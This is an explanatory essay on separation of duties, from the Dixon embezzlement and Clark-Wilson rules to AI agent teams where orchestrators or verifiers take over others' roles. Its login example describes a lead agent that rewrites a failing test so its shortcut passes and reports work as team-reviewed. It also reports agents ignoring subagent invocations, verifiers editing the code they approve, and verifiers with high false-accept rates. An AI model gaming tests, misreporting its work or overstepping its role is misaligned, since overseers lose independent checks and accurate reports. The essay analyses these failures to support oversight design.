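# Separation of Duties in AI Agent Systems, and What Is Lost When the Supervisor Does the Work

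## Separation of duties and the roles in an agent system

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out all the sensitive steps of one transaction, such as making a change and approving it. Accountants applied it to cash and ledgers long before computers existed, and computer security researchers later turned it into rules that a machine could enforce. It now matters for AI because developers often split a task among several agents, with one planning the work, another carrying it out, and another checking the result or watching for dangerous actions. But a planning agent may write the code itself instead of handing it on, and a checking agent may repair faulty work and then approve its own repair. Sometimes this is harmless, and sometimes it removes the safeguard that the division was meant to provide. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the division provides,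 which is easier to see in a payment than in software.

### One payment

Suppose a town owes a contractor $10,000 for mending a road. Someone has to authorise the payment by agreeing that the town owes the money. Someone makes the payment by cheque or transfer, and someone records it in the books. At the end of the month, someone reconciles the books by comparing them with the bank statement and looking for entries that appear in only one of the two.

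A clerk might want to pay a friend's fake company. If different people perform these four duties, the manager will not recognise the invoice, or the bank statement will show a payment that is missing from the books. The clerk can still steal, but only with an accomplice or when nobody is checking. If one person performs all four duties, every check only compares that person's records with other records they produced.

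Rita Crundwell, the comptroller and treasurer of Dixon, Illinois, stole $53.7 million from the city of about 16,000 people over two decades. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she opened a secret bank account in the city's name in 1990, moved city money into it, and forged 159 invoices from the State of Illinois to satisfy the city's auditors. She also picked up the city's mail, so that nobody else saw the account's statements. The account came to light in 2011, when she took a long unpaid holiday and the employee standing in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements. The mayor reported her to law enforcement that autumn, and she was arrested in April 2012.

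Dixon had auditors, but they saw only evidence that Crundwell had handled. During one of her absences, her stand-in read a document she had not prepared or filtered, and found the fraud that the auditors had missed for twenty years.

### The classical formulations

The computer science version goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. One is separation of privilege, the idea that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The tutorial's examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

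That account covers accidents as well as betrayals, so the principle is meant to guard against more than deliberate wrongdoing. It also includes programs among the possible keyholders, although it was written decades before any program could review another program's work in plain English. A companion principle, least privilege, holds that every user and program should have only the privileges its job requires. The two principles belong together in practice because giving two parties different jobs achieves little if both have the privileges for both jobs.

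*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) is the fullest classical treatment of separation of duties. Military computer security at the time was mostly about secrecy, or who may read what. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, or whether anyone can change the data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets and accounts. They found two mechanisms central to commercial practice.

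One is the well-formed transaction, in which a user may change data only through set procedures that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a cheque requires an entry in the cash account and a matching one in accounts payable, and anyone can later test whether the two balance. Bookkeepers also wrote in ink and corrected errors with further entries, so an erasure was itself a sign of fraud.

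Balanced books can still be false, and a computer cannot check whether a record of delivered goods corresponds to any goods in the warehouse. The other mechanism, separation of duties, addresses this problem. Clark and Wilson split a purchase into authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising the payment, with a different person at each step. The records should then match reality unless some of these people conspire. If one person can do every step, that person can place an order with a fictitious company and pay for it, and the books will still balance.

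From this they drew what they called perhaps the most basic rule of the kind, that a person who is allowed to create or certify a procedure must not execute it, at least on live data. To certify a procedure is to inspect it and vouch that it does what it should. It therefore takes at least two people to change how the books can be altered.

Clark and Wilson's formal model has nine rules, five that people must certify and four that the computer must enforce. The separation of certifying from executing is one of the enforced rules. They insisted that no sequence of operations open to a user should let that user change the list of who may run which procedure on which data, because an untrustworthy user could otherwise get around the controls by editing the list. They also wanted to rely on enforcement instead of certification as much as possible, because certification is complex, error-prone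 and must be repeated after every change to a program.

A design in the workshop papers printed with Clark and Wilson's article applies separation of duties very literally. Programmers write candidate procedures but cannot see the live data. Certifiers copy a candidate into a workspace where they can read it but not modify it, and they keep their notes and intermediate results in a separate scratch area so that these never mix with the procedure they are judging. Once they have installed a procedure, they cannot run it. A certifier who spots even a one-character mistake cannot fix it and has to send the candidate back to a programmer. Though this looks pedantic, it ensures that certifiers approve only procedures that no certifier wrote.

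The rule is now a routine part of security standards. It appears as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a large catalogue of controls from the American standards institute NIST. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to define access authorisations that support the separation. The accompanying discussion, which also appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit, and that an organisation has to look at all its systems together because violations can span several of them. For example, a person may hold permissions that are harmless in each of two systems but dangerous in combination.

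Auditors' ethics codes address the same problem when it arises from honest error. The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA (2025), lists several kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement. A self-interest threat comes from money or some other stake. A self-review threat is the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work or an earlier judgement, whether their own or a colleague's at the same firm, when relying on it to make a present judgement. The board's example is an accountant who does the feasibility study for buying a company and later decides how to account for the purchase.

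The threat in that example does not depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest. The accountant has already settled certain questions and is now badly placed to reopen them. The definition also covers colleagues, so giving the review to one of them does not automatically remove the threat. When a threat is too high, IESBA's options are to eliminate the circumstances that create it, apply safeguards, or decline the work. For AI agents, the self-review threat is probably a better starting point than embezzlement, because we don't have to assume that the agent has bad intentions, or any intentions.

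### Never the same person, or never the same item

The rule has a strict version and a flexible one. Under static separation, a person never holds both roles, so someone who enters invoices cannot approve payment for any invoice. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles, but never for the same item.

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 paper by Nash and Poland of a British security company, argues that real offices mostly use dynamic separation of duties. Its example is a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them against the goods received and the agreed price, and supervisors authorise payment. Each group officially has its own step, but in practice an officer with nothing to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor will take over verifying a complicated one. However, an officer never verifies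 an invoice they entered themselves, and a supervisor never authorises payment on an invoice they verified themselves.

They proposed a simple way for a computer to enforce this. Each user has a list of the transaction types they may perform. Each invoice has a label with one slot per transaction type, where the system records who performed that transaction. Before allowing another transaction, the system checks that the user's list includes it, that the invoice permits it, and that the user's name is not already in another slot on that invoice. If someone later changes the data in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the system empties the slot for that step, and the step must be repeated.

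Their lunch-break problem is worth knowing about too. At midday only one person with authority to approve a payment may be in the office, and that person may already have verified the invoice. If the rule requires everyone to wait, Nash and Poland warned, people will break it, for example by borrowing passwords. Their solution is to let another colleague who is authorised to verify invoices redo the verification. The colleague's name replaces the supervisor's in that slot, much as one person crosses out a signature and another signs instead, and the supervisor is then free to authorise. The work goes on and the duties stay apart. (Emergencies in which nobody else is available at all are harder.)

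### Agents, tools, context and permissions

A language model takes in a text and produces a continuation. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and connects it to tools, which are operations the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command, searching the web or sending a message. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model first outputs a request to open a file. The program opens the file and adds its contents to the text. The model then runs on the longer text and outputs an edit, which the program applies. Next the model outputs a request to run the test. The loop continues until the model outputs a statement that the job is finished.

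A model's context is all the text in its input when it answers, including the user's request, the developer's instructions, tool results, and the model's own earlier output in the conversation. Developers can therefore make several agents from one model by giving each a different context. For example, they can instruct one copy to plan and another to review.

Permissions are limits that software outside the model places on what a tool request can do. If a reviewing agent works through an account with read-only access, an attempt to edit a file fails, whatever the model produces. If the agent is only instructed in its context not to edit files, it will often comply, but nothing stops it when it does not. A prompt-only role exists only as an instruction, while an enforced role is limited by permissions. Clark and Wilson would not have counted a prompt-only role as a control, because the agent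 it is meant to control can ignore it.

Four roles recur in these systems. Their names vary from one developer to the next, but the functions are fairly stable.

- The orchestrator, or lead agent, plans a task, hands parts of it to other agents and combines their results.
- The executor changes files, runs commands or otherwise acts on the world.
- The verifier decides whether finished work is accepted.
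- The monitor watches actions as an agent proposes or takes them, and can flag or stop them.

A verifier checks a finished piece of work, usually without time pressure, while a monitor checks a single action in a sequence that may not be over and has to react before the next one. People can fill any of these roles, and in many systems a person is the final verifier.

### The duties in a code change

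A change to a shared body of code goes through steps much like those of the payment. The table shows a common arrangement.

| Duty | In the payment | In a code change | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | A manager agrees that the town owes the money | Someone approves the change for the shared code | Verifier, often a person |
| Execute | A clerk sends the money | Someone edits the files and runs commands | Executor |
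| Record | A bookkeeper enters the payment | The version history and activity log store who did what | Software outside the agents |
| Reconcile | Someone compares the books with the bank statement | Tests and reviewers compare what the code does with what the user asked for | Verifier and automated tests |

The roles do not match exactly. Reconciliation happens after the payment, because nobody can test a payment without making it. Code can run in a test environment first, so most of the comparison happens before approval, and one verifier commonly does both the comparison and the approval. The orchestrator has no row in the table. It resembles the person who places the order, and its choices determine how everyone downstream understands the job. The monitor belongs in the "execute" row, like a bank's fraud desk that can hold a transfer.

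Two duties conflict when one exists to check the other, and they collapse when one party holds both over the same item. This is the dynamic version of the rule, which seems right for agents because they can easily change roles between tasks. An agent can write one change and review another agent's change without collapsing the duties, but a verifier that corrects a line in a change and then approves that change has collapsed them, even if the correction was good. Under Nash and Poland's labels, the edit would clear any recorded approval, and a different party would have to approve the change.

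Role takeover is any case of a component doing work assigned to another role. Collapse is the narrower case in which the same component both makes and approves the work. An orchestrator that writes the code itself has taken over the executor's role, but making and approving are still separate if a different component verifies the code, although the system may have lost other things. They collapse when the orchestrator also accepts the result.

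What counts as one party is less obvious. Clark and Wilson had employees in mind, who have separate memories and their own reasons to worry about getting caught. Two agents may be the same model with different instructions, or even a single conversation in which the model writes something and is then asked to review it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word principal for the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and called it the unit of accountability. By that measure, two agents that share an account are one party, even if their instructions differ. Giving them separate accounts establishes who is accountable, but does not make their judgements independent.

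### What a split provides

Separating the doer from the checker provides four things: a chance to veto an action before it takes effect, an independent judgement, a record of who decided, and a handoff that others can inspect. When the two roles merge, a system can lose one of these and keep the rest, so "the agent did its own review" is too vague to show how much has gone wrong.

A veto before the effect lets a party other than the doer stop an action before it takes effect. In Clark and Wilson's purchase example, the payment should not go out until the three earlier steps are properly complete. A gate in a software system works the same way, holding work back until it has a required approval or test result. Finding the problem later is a poor substitute when the action is hard to undo. Crundwell stole $53.7 million, and by the time she was sentenced, federal marshals had recovered a little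 over $12 million by selling her horses and other property.

An independent judgement comes from a party that did not make the choices under review. Self-review threatens this independence, which can be lost even when every formal step is completed. If the same agent writes and approves a change, the log still contains an approval, and there was still a point at which approval could have been refused. Independence also depends on the evidence the reviewer sees. A reviewer who reads only the doer's summary is in much the same position as Dixon's auditors, who were shown forged invoices.

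A record of who decided lets people reconstruct events and hold somebody to account. Clark and Wilson required every procedure to write to an append-only log with enough information to show later what the operation did, and their proposed criteria for commercial systems had the log name the authorising user. If one party filled every role, a log that shows this is accurate and useful as a warning, but a log that lists that party under two names is worse than none, because a later reader will take it as proof of a check that never took place.

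When one party hands work to another, it has to put the work in a form the other can read, such as an invoice, a written task, or a list of changed lines. Third parties can then read it too. An orchestrator that delegates must write down what it wants done, so a person can compare that text with the original request and notice any differences. If the orchestrator does the work itself, it doesn't need to write this down, and outsiders lose that chance to catch a misunderstanding, even if the finished code is good.

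### Collusion and shared errors

Separation of duties does not protect against parties who collude. NIST claims only that it reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", and Clark and Wilson noted that auditors certify a system as correct on the assumption that no collusion has occurred. They conceded that this assumption might look risky, but said that separation of duties had controlled fraud very effectively in practice. To make collusion harder, they suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that conspirators cannot count on being chosen together.

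Nash and Poland described a cruder commercial device, a hand-held unit that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between banks. It produced a code only after two officers had approved the instruction, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team. Each day managers activated one or two officers from each team. Several thousand units were in use, and auditors widely accepted them. Such measures work on people because a conspiracy takes trust and time to arrange, and because a would-be conspirator risks approaching someone who will report it. It is an open question whether anything similar holds among AI agents, and nothing in the accounting tradition answers it.

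The rule also does not stop errors that both parties share. If the purchasing officer and the supervisor check an invoice against the same outdated price list, both will sign in good faith and the town will pay the wrong amount, even though their duties were properly separated. Human organisations get some unplanned protection from this because two employees rarely have the same training and the same blind spots, but two agents that run on the same model may well share both.

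## When the planning agent starts doing the work

An orchestrator often has the same tools as the agents it directs, so only its prompt makes it a planner. It can then stop delegating at any point in a job.

### One session

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to change a website so that visitors stay logged in until 30 days after their last visit. The change affects the server, the browser code and the tests, so the lead agent starts three workers and writes a task for each. Each worker edits its own copy of the code. The lead reads what they return, merges what it accepts into the shared version, and tells the user when the job is finished.

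So far nothing is missing. The server worker's task contains the words "30 days after the last visit", which anyone can compare with the user's request. The lead has written none of the code it will judge.

Then the server worker sends nothing for several minutes. It may be running a slow test, it may have stopped after an error, or it may have finished without updating the task list. The lead could message it, start a replacement or wait, all of which take time but leave the safeguards in place.

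Instead, the lead opens the server files and starts editing. This first removes the handoff. The written task still exists, but the lead now works from its whole conversation and can depart from the task without telling anyone. Suppose the code doesn't record last visits, and adding that record would mean changing the database. The lead counts the 30 days from login instead, because that's easier. A worker might have taken the same shortcut, but the lead could then have compared the worker's code with the task.

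When the lead does a worker's task itself, the system also loses a veto. The lead could have refused to merge the worker's change, but its own edit goes directly into the shared version. Depending on the session's permissions, a person or a monitor may still be able to block the edit. If the worker was only slow, its version will arrive later and conflict with the lead's.

Next the lead runs the tests. One fails because it expects a visitor who logged in 40 days ago and came back yesterday to still be logged in. The lead concludes that the test is out of date and rewrites it, and all the tests pass. They would still catch a crash, but the session has lost its independent judgement, because the agent that took the shortcut also decided whether it was a mistake.

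Finally, the lead marks the server task complete and reports that the team has implemented and tested the change. The task list now shows a finished task under the worker's name. A detailed activity log would show which agent made the edits, but the user has no reason to open it. This is the easiest of the four losses to avoid, since the lead only has to report that it made the server change itself and that no other agent has reviewed it.

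### What current products do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature in which one session leads a team of others. Anthropic's manual for the feature, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, warns that the lead sometimes starts implementing tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates. It advises the user to tell the lead, "Wait for your teammates to complete their tasks before proceeding". The manual also warns that the lead may treat the team as finished while tasks are still open, and advises telling it to keep going. The manual does not give a rate for either problem.

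Both remedies are further instructions to an agent that has already stopped following its instructions. They also depend on the user watching closely enough to notice that this has happened.

Early in 2026 the product had a stronger restriction, called "delegate mode", which the user switched on with a keyboard shortcut. Osmani's February 2026 guide, *Claude Code Swarms*, explained that it limited the lead to starting, messaging and shutting down teammates and managing the task list, so the lead could not touch code at all. Osmani presented it as the answer to a common problem, the lead getting distracted and building things itself. Delegate mode enforced the orchestrator's role instead of relying on the prompt alone.

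Delegate mode seems to be gone. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* did not include it among the six modes listed in early December 2026. The manual for agent teams does not mention it either, and neither page explains its absence. Users can still write deny rules, which block a chosen tool in every mode, but these are a clumsy substitute. Teammates load their settings from the same sources as the lead, so a rule against editing files would probably stop them too. A lead that can still run shell commands can also change files without the editing tool.

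The same thing happens in Cursor, a rival code editor, where a user can define a specialised subagent and call it by name. A bug report on the company's forum, *Agent ignores explicit /subagent invocation and fulfills request directly*, describes a user who called a subagent to add tests, but the main agent searched the code and wrote the tests itself. The subagent had its own rules for writing tests. Because it never started, those rules never entered any agent's context, and the main agent broke them.

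Cursor's reply confirmed that typing the subagent's name adds only "a prompt-level hint rather than a hard enforcement". The user had also asked the agent for an explanation, and the agent said it had been too eager to write the code. That answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can give a plausible but false account of its behaviour. The sequence of tool requests is better evidence, and it shows that no subagent ran.

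### How training can teach an orchestrator to work alone

The best-documented cause comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a numerical reward strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Moonshot AI used it to train its Kimi K2.5 model as an orchestrator that can run up to 100 subagents at once. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a failure called serial collapse, in which the orchestrator defaults to doing all the work itself even though it could start subagents. Moonshot AI's announcement post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, calls this a common failure mode.

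The technical report describes serial collapse as a local optimum, a strategy that beats every small variation on it even though a quite different strategy would do better. An orchestrator could end up there because it splits tasks badly and writes poor instructions early in training, so its first attempts at delegation probably score worse than working alone. The reward then reinforces working alone, and the orchestrator delegates less and gets less practice at it. Feedback about delegation is also noisy, because the quality of the final answer doesn't always match the quality of the subagents' work.

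Moonshot's countermeasure was a reward with three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (parallel term) + λ₂ × (finish term) + (performance term)

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, so that it keeps trying delegation before it has learned to do it well. On its own, this term would encourage the orchestrator to collect reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The finish term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts toward the reward.

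Moonshot also froze the subagents so that only the orchestrator learned, which made it easier to trace successes and failures to the orchestrator's decisions. It limited each attempt by "critical steps" instead of total steps. At each stage of a job, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. An orchestrator that does four 20-step subtasks itself uses 80 critical steps. If it hands them to four subagents at once, it uses about 21. If one of the four subtasks takes 65 steps and the others take 5 each, delegation reduces the total only to about 66, so adding agents helps much only when the work is split well.

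Moonshot reports that the trained system finished broad search tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and that its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a later benchmark of orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer in parallel and got at least as large a speed-up, so training an orchestrator to use subagents doesn't guarantee that it uses them well.

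None of the three reward terms concerns checking. An orchestrator trained this way should learn to delegate when that makes the result better or faster. If it could finish a small, risky change alone in two steps, the reward would not favour involving a second party.

It is unknown whether serial collapse also explains the behaviour of Claude Code's lead. Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found Kimi to be the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Public material on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex does not disclose whether either company trains its models to coordinate agents. Zhang also found no published method in the collection that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop, the decision a lead gets wrong when it reports a job as done too early.

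Sometimes a planning agent does the work itself because the vendor has instructed it to. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a third-party summary of a July release, lists new guidance for the model to do small subtasks itself and start agents only when the user asks. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, relays a user's report of a similar instruction for Claude Opus 5 and notes that Anthropic has not confirmed it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 delegates better without being told to. Both could be true if the model is readier to delegate but the product's instructions limit delegation to save money. Users who rely on a reviewing subagent as a check therefore can't assume that it will start by itself. Mercer recommends calling it with an @-mention, which guarantees that it runs, according to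 Anthropic's documentation.

### What the role instructions contribute

In November 2026, Yang, Thakur and colleagues tested how much of a division of labour comes from the wording of the prompts (*Beyond Division of Labor*, 2026). They did this by deleting the wording. The same model played a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, which took turns in that order for at most six rounds per problem. Each answer the Reviewer approved went to an outside evaluator, which knew the correct solution and returned either a pass or a fail with a hint.

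In one version, each agent had ordinary role instructions, including a rule that the Planner must not compute or state the final answer. In the other, all three agents got the same prompt, which told them they were three agents solving a problem together and asked each for its current best answer. The order of turns, the number of model calls and the evaluator stayed the same. Yang and colleagues tested three open models on up to 1,600 competition mathematics problems, and two of them also on 574 college science problems.

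When the agents had roles, all three gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds on the mathematics problems. Without roles, the figure was at least 84.6% for every model. Most of the change came from the Planner, which seldom answered with roles but nearly always did without them. The Executor answered in both versions, and for two of the models it visibly redid calculations the Planner had already done. The role-free prompt asked for an answer, which explains part of the high figure, but the result still suggests that the division of work depended on a single "must not" in the Planner's instructions.

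Without separate Planner and Executor roles, the accuracy of the first submitted answer was unchanged for two models and about five percentage points higher for the third. The same model solves the problem whether it acts as Planner or Executor, so this result is not very surprising.

The teams differed in how often they recovered from a wrong first answer. With the model gemma-4, the role-free team fixed 61% of its failures on the mathematics problems, compared with 22% for the team with roles. The main suspected cause was the Reviewer, which often withheld approval and so kept the team from submitting answers to the evaluator and getting its hints. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted the answer in every round, with or without approval, recovery on 400 of the problems rose from 20% to 61%. They ran that test only once, with one model, but it suggests that a strict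 internal checker can do harm when it keeps answers from reaching a much better check.

In the experiment, role collapse didn't reduce first-answer accuracy on problems that one model could solve alone, with a final check that no agent could alter. This doesn't show that role collapse is harmless in general, because few software teams have an evaluator with access to the right answer. In the login example, the tests were the nearest thing to one, and the lead could rewrite them.

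A further version enforced the split through the message format by making the Planner fill in a form with no field for an answer. The Planner never gave an answer in a first round, but a model acting as judge still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of those rounds, because the Planner could do the calculation and put it in the plan. Enforcement also made the system brittle, and between 8% and 17% of runs never finished, mostly because agents used up their retries on malformed messages. Overall accuracy did not improve.

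### When the lead should do the work

There is a good case for letting the lead take over, in large part because it has context the workers lack. It has read the user's whole request and every correction since. In Claude Code, a teammate gets the project's general instructions and whatever the lead writes for it, but not the lead's conversation with the user. If a worker is stuck because its task description left out a necessary fact, the lead may be the only agent that has it.

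Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, use the term "coordination tax" for the overhead of compressing shared knowledge into messages. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving every arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program combined their outputs. In what they call a centralised team, an orchestrator directed the other agents and checked their work. In the third kind, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined debate with an orchestrator.

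The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can search different sources at the same time, the centralised team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent in relative terms. On PlanCraft, a set of planning puzzles in the game Minecraft, the centralised team scored 50.3% lower than the single agent, and the independent team scored 70% lower.

In one PlanCraft puzzle, for example, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third had anything useful to do. The team used much of its fixed budget on messages about these three steps.

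Compared with using a single agent, coordination added 58% overhead for independent teams, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for the mixed design. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough because their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance. The strongest models in the study date from 2025. Current models can solve far more tasks alone, so if the threshold still holds, the lead's best choice will more often be to do the work itself.

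When repairing real software bugs, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent, though each arrangement was tested on only 20 bugs. In its manual, Anthropic likewise recommends a single session or ordinary subagents for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies. It also warns that each added teammate uses its own tokens (the units of text that users pay for).

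The best argument against the lead taking over is also about context. Osmani argues that models perform worse as their context fills up, and that a project manager's notes get in the way of fixing a small display bug. A lead that takes over has all those notes in its context, and every file it opens adds more. This is a practitioner's argument, not a measurement, but it is a reason to try a fresh worker with a better task description before the lead starts editing.

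The comparison by Kim and colleagues also suggests a risk when the lead takes over only part of the job. They estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures as a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, where the orchestrator checked results before combining them. Final error rates differed much less, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. A lead that is busy with the server code has less of its budget left for reading what the other workers send back. If it skips that reading, the team still has the overhead of an orchestrator but loses the error checking.

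### A wasted team or a missing check

Suppose a person, or a separate verifier that the lead cannot overrule, reviews the finished change in the login example against the user's original request. The lead's takeover then wastes the server worker's tokens and may cause two versions to conflict, but the reviewer can still find the shortcut and reject the change. This is role takeover without collapse, and it may be the better way to work on a small sequential task.

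If the lead was the only reviewer of the worker's code, the change goes unreviewed when the lead takes over and writes it. The code and the lead's report to the user may be the same as they would be if a separate reviewer remained. Telling the two cases apart requires asking who would have reviewed the worker's code and whether that reviewer is still separate from the author.

A takeover can also remove limits on how the work is done, even when a reviewer remains. Cursor's main agent skipped the subagent's rules for writing tests. In Claude Code, a user can restrict a type of worker to a short list of tools, but a lead that does the worker's job uses its own list, which is usually longer. A reviewer who sees only the finished code may not notice that an agent with wider access produced it.

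Nash and Poland's rule for the purchasing office handles most of this without forbidding takeovers. A lead may finish a stuck worker's task if it gives up the right to accept that work and reports that it has done so. That worker, or a new one, can then review the change against the original task. In the login example, the reviewer would find that the code counts 30 days from login, not from the last visit as the task specified.

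## When the checking agent edits the work it is checking

A separate verifier may still read code that a lead agent writes, but a verifier that writes code is also the agent due to check it, so takeover and collapse usually happen in the same step. *ATC* (2026), which presents a method for holding agents to their roles, calls role takeover "role drift". *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it "role overstepping" and gives the example of a code reviewer that changes the code instead of only commenting on it.

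### A verdict and a repair

A verifier that only gives a verdict leaves the work unchanged. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), a test of coding-agent teams, the reviewer can comment, request changes or approve, but only the implementer can edit. If the verifier repairs the work itself, the version it approves is no longer the one the executor submitted.

Suppose an online shop wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more after discounts, and a $6 shipping charge on all others. The executor writes the condition for free shipping as `subtotal - discount > 50`. The verifier notices that an order of exactly $50 would be charged $6.

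A verifier that can give verdicts but not edit code rejects the change and explains why. The executor replaces `>` with `>=`, and the verifier reads the new line and approves the change, so every line has been read by an agent other than the one that wrote it.

A verifier that can edit may fix the line itself. To fix the $50 order, it rewrites the condition as `subtotal >= 50`, tests a $50 order without a discount, sees that it ships free, and approves. But the new condition also gives free shipping to a $55 order with a $10 coupon, which comes to $45 and should be charged for shipping. The executor's line handled that order correctly.

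The approval now covers lines that the executor wrote and the verifier judged, plus a line that the verifier wrote and nobody else has read. The log shows one approval for the whole change. The verifier also faces what accountants call a self-review threat, since a model may rate code more favorably once it has written some of it.

As a compromise, the verifier can propose an exact replacement and let someone else decide whether to apply it. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* works this way by default. Bugbot reviews pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and Autofix starts agents that test and propose fixes for the problems Bugbot finds. A person then previews the changes and merges them with a command. Users can also set Autofix to push its changes to the branch automatically. Someone who later reviews the whole pull request may still read the fix, but this setting removes the only step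 devoted to reviewing it.

### A benchmark with locked roles

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., May 2026) provides the most direct evidence on verifiers that edit. It compares roles that exist only in prompts with roles that the operating system enforces. Its lead author, Yubin Kim, also led the earlier comparison of single agents with four kinds of team. The benchmark has 851 task templates, mostly software repairs, with some data analysis and incident response. A fixed script, not a model, grades each result.

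Each role runs in its own container, a sealed environment that holds only the files and tools the role may use.

| Permission | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the code | No | Yes | No |
| Run commands and tests | No | Yes | No |
| Write the final verdict | No | No | Yes |

The executor gets a short brief and whatever the planner sends it. In 161 of the templates, Kim and colleagues put critical constraints only in the full requirements, so the executor cannot infer them from the brief or the code. The verifier reads the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs. It can send feedback but can't run tests itself.

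The planned comparison had 450 runs, covering 25 tasks with two variants each, models from three vendors, and three conditions. In the prompt-only condition, the three roles shared their tools and message history. In the enforced condition, each role had its own environment and message history. A third condition kept the enforced permissions but let the roles share one conversation. After exclusions, 400 valid runs remained.

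Prompt-only teams passed 42.7% of their runs and enforced teams passed 40.5%, a difference well within chance. But verifiers in the prompt-only teams tried to edit the executor's code 3.6 times as often (256 attempts versus 72). The enforced verifiers had no write access to the code, so their 72 attempts should have changed nothing.

These figures count turns, so a verifier that tries ten edits in one run adds ten to the total, and the ratio can't be used to tell how many runs had a takeover. Enforcement also didn't improve compliance overall. The share of turns that broke a role boundary was 6.4% in the prompt-only condition and 6.2% in the enforced one, and the planned test of compliance found no significant difference. While verifier edits fell, cases of the executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416, so the combined total fell only from 517 to 488.

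One likely reason for the extra planning is that an executor without the shared history has less information about the task. In a separate set of 792 runs, Kim and colleagues tracked key terms from the requirements and found that, on average, only 21% of those the planner passed on appeared in the executor's commands and their output. An executor can act on an instruction without repeating its words, so this figure is a lower bound. Locking a role still seems to have moved some of the boundary-crossing elsewhere.

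The study also cannot show how much of the drop in verifier edits came from the permissions, because the enforced condition separated the histories too. The shared-history condition could have distinguished the two effects, but a quota failure at one vendor affected 48 of its 150 runs, and Kim and colleagues call its result inconclusive.

### Why the pass rate hides a takeover

The grader checks only the finished files, so a run passes whether the verifier confirms the executor's correct code or fixes code the executor got wrong. Only in the first case has a second party judged the code that passed. If the same model fills both roles, letting the verifier edit amounts to giving that model a few more turns at the task, which can easily produce as many correct answers as a real division of labour.

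TeamBench's grader runs after the verifier has finished, so a bad repair shows up as a failed run, whereas a bad repair in the shop's code goes live with an approval. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmark reports include the rate of role violations alongside the pass rate.

There is some evidence that smaller models also produce worse work when agents leave their roles. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model in ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Tasks in which some agent overstepped scored about 21% lower and took 86% longer. This comparison is weak evidence, because hard tasks could cause both the overstepping and the low scores. Better evidence comes from runs in which they adjusted the model's internal activity during generation to keep each agent in its role. These runs had far less overstepping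 and scored about 10% to 11% higher. The figures cover every role, so they do not measure the effect of reviewers' edits alone.

### How good the verdicts were

Verifiers that stuck to verdicts on TeamBench judged badly, so restricting verifiers to verdicts is not a simple remedy. The evidence comes from a larger experiment that tried every assignment of three models to the three roles, with 25 tasks and three rounds, for a total of 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of them, the verifier left a valid verdict that Kim and colleagues could compare with the grader's.

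The verifiers approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the grader, a false-accept rate of 49.4%, but rejected only 20 of the 305 that passed (6.6%). Their errors were heavily skewed towards approval. Gemini-3 Flash approved 77% of failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 60%, and GPT-5.4 Mini 36%.

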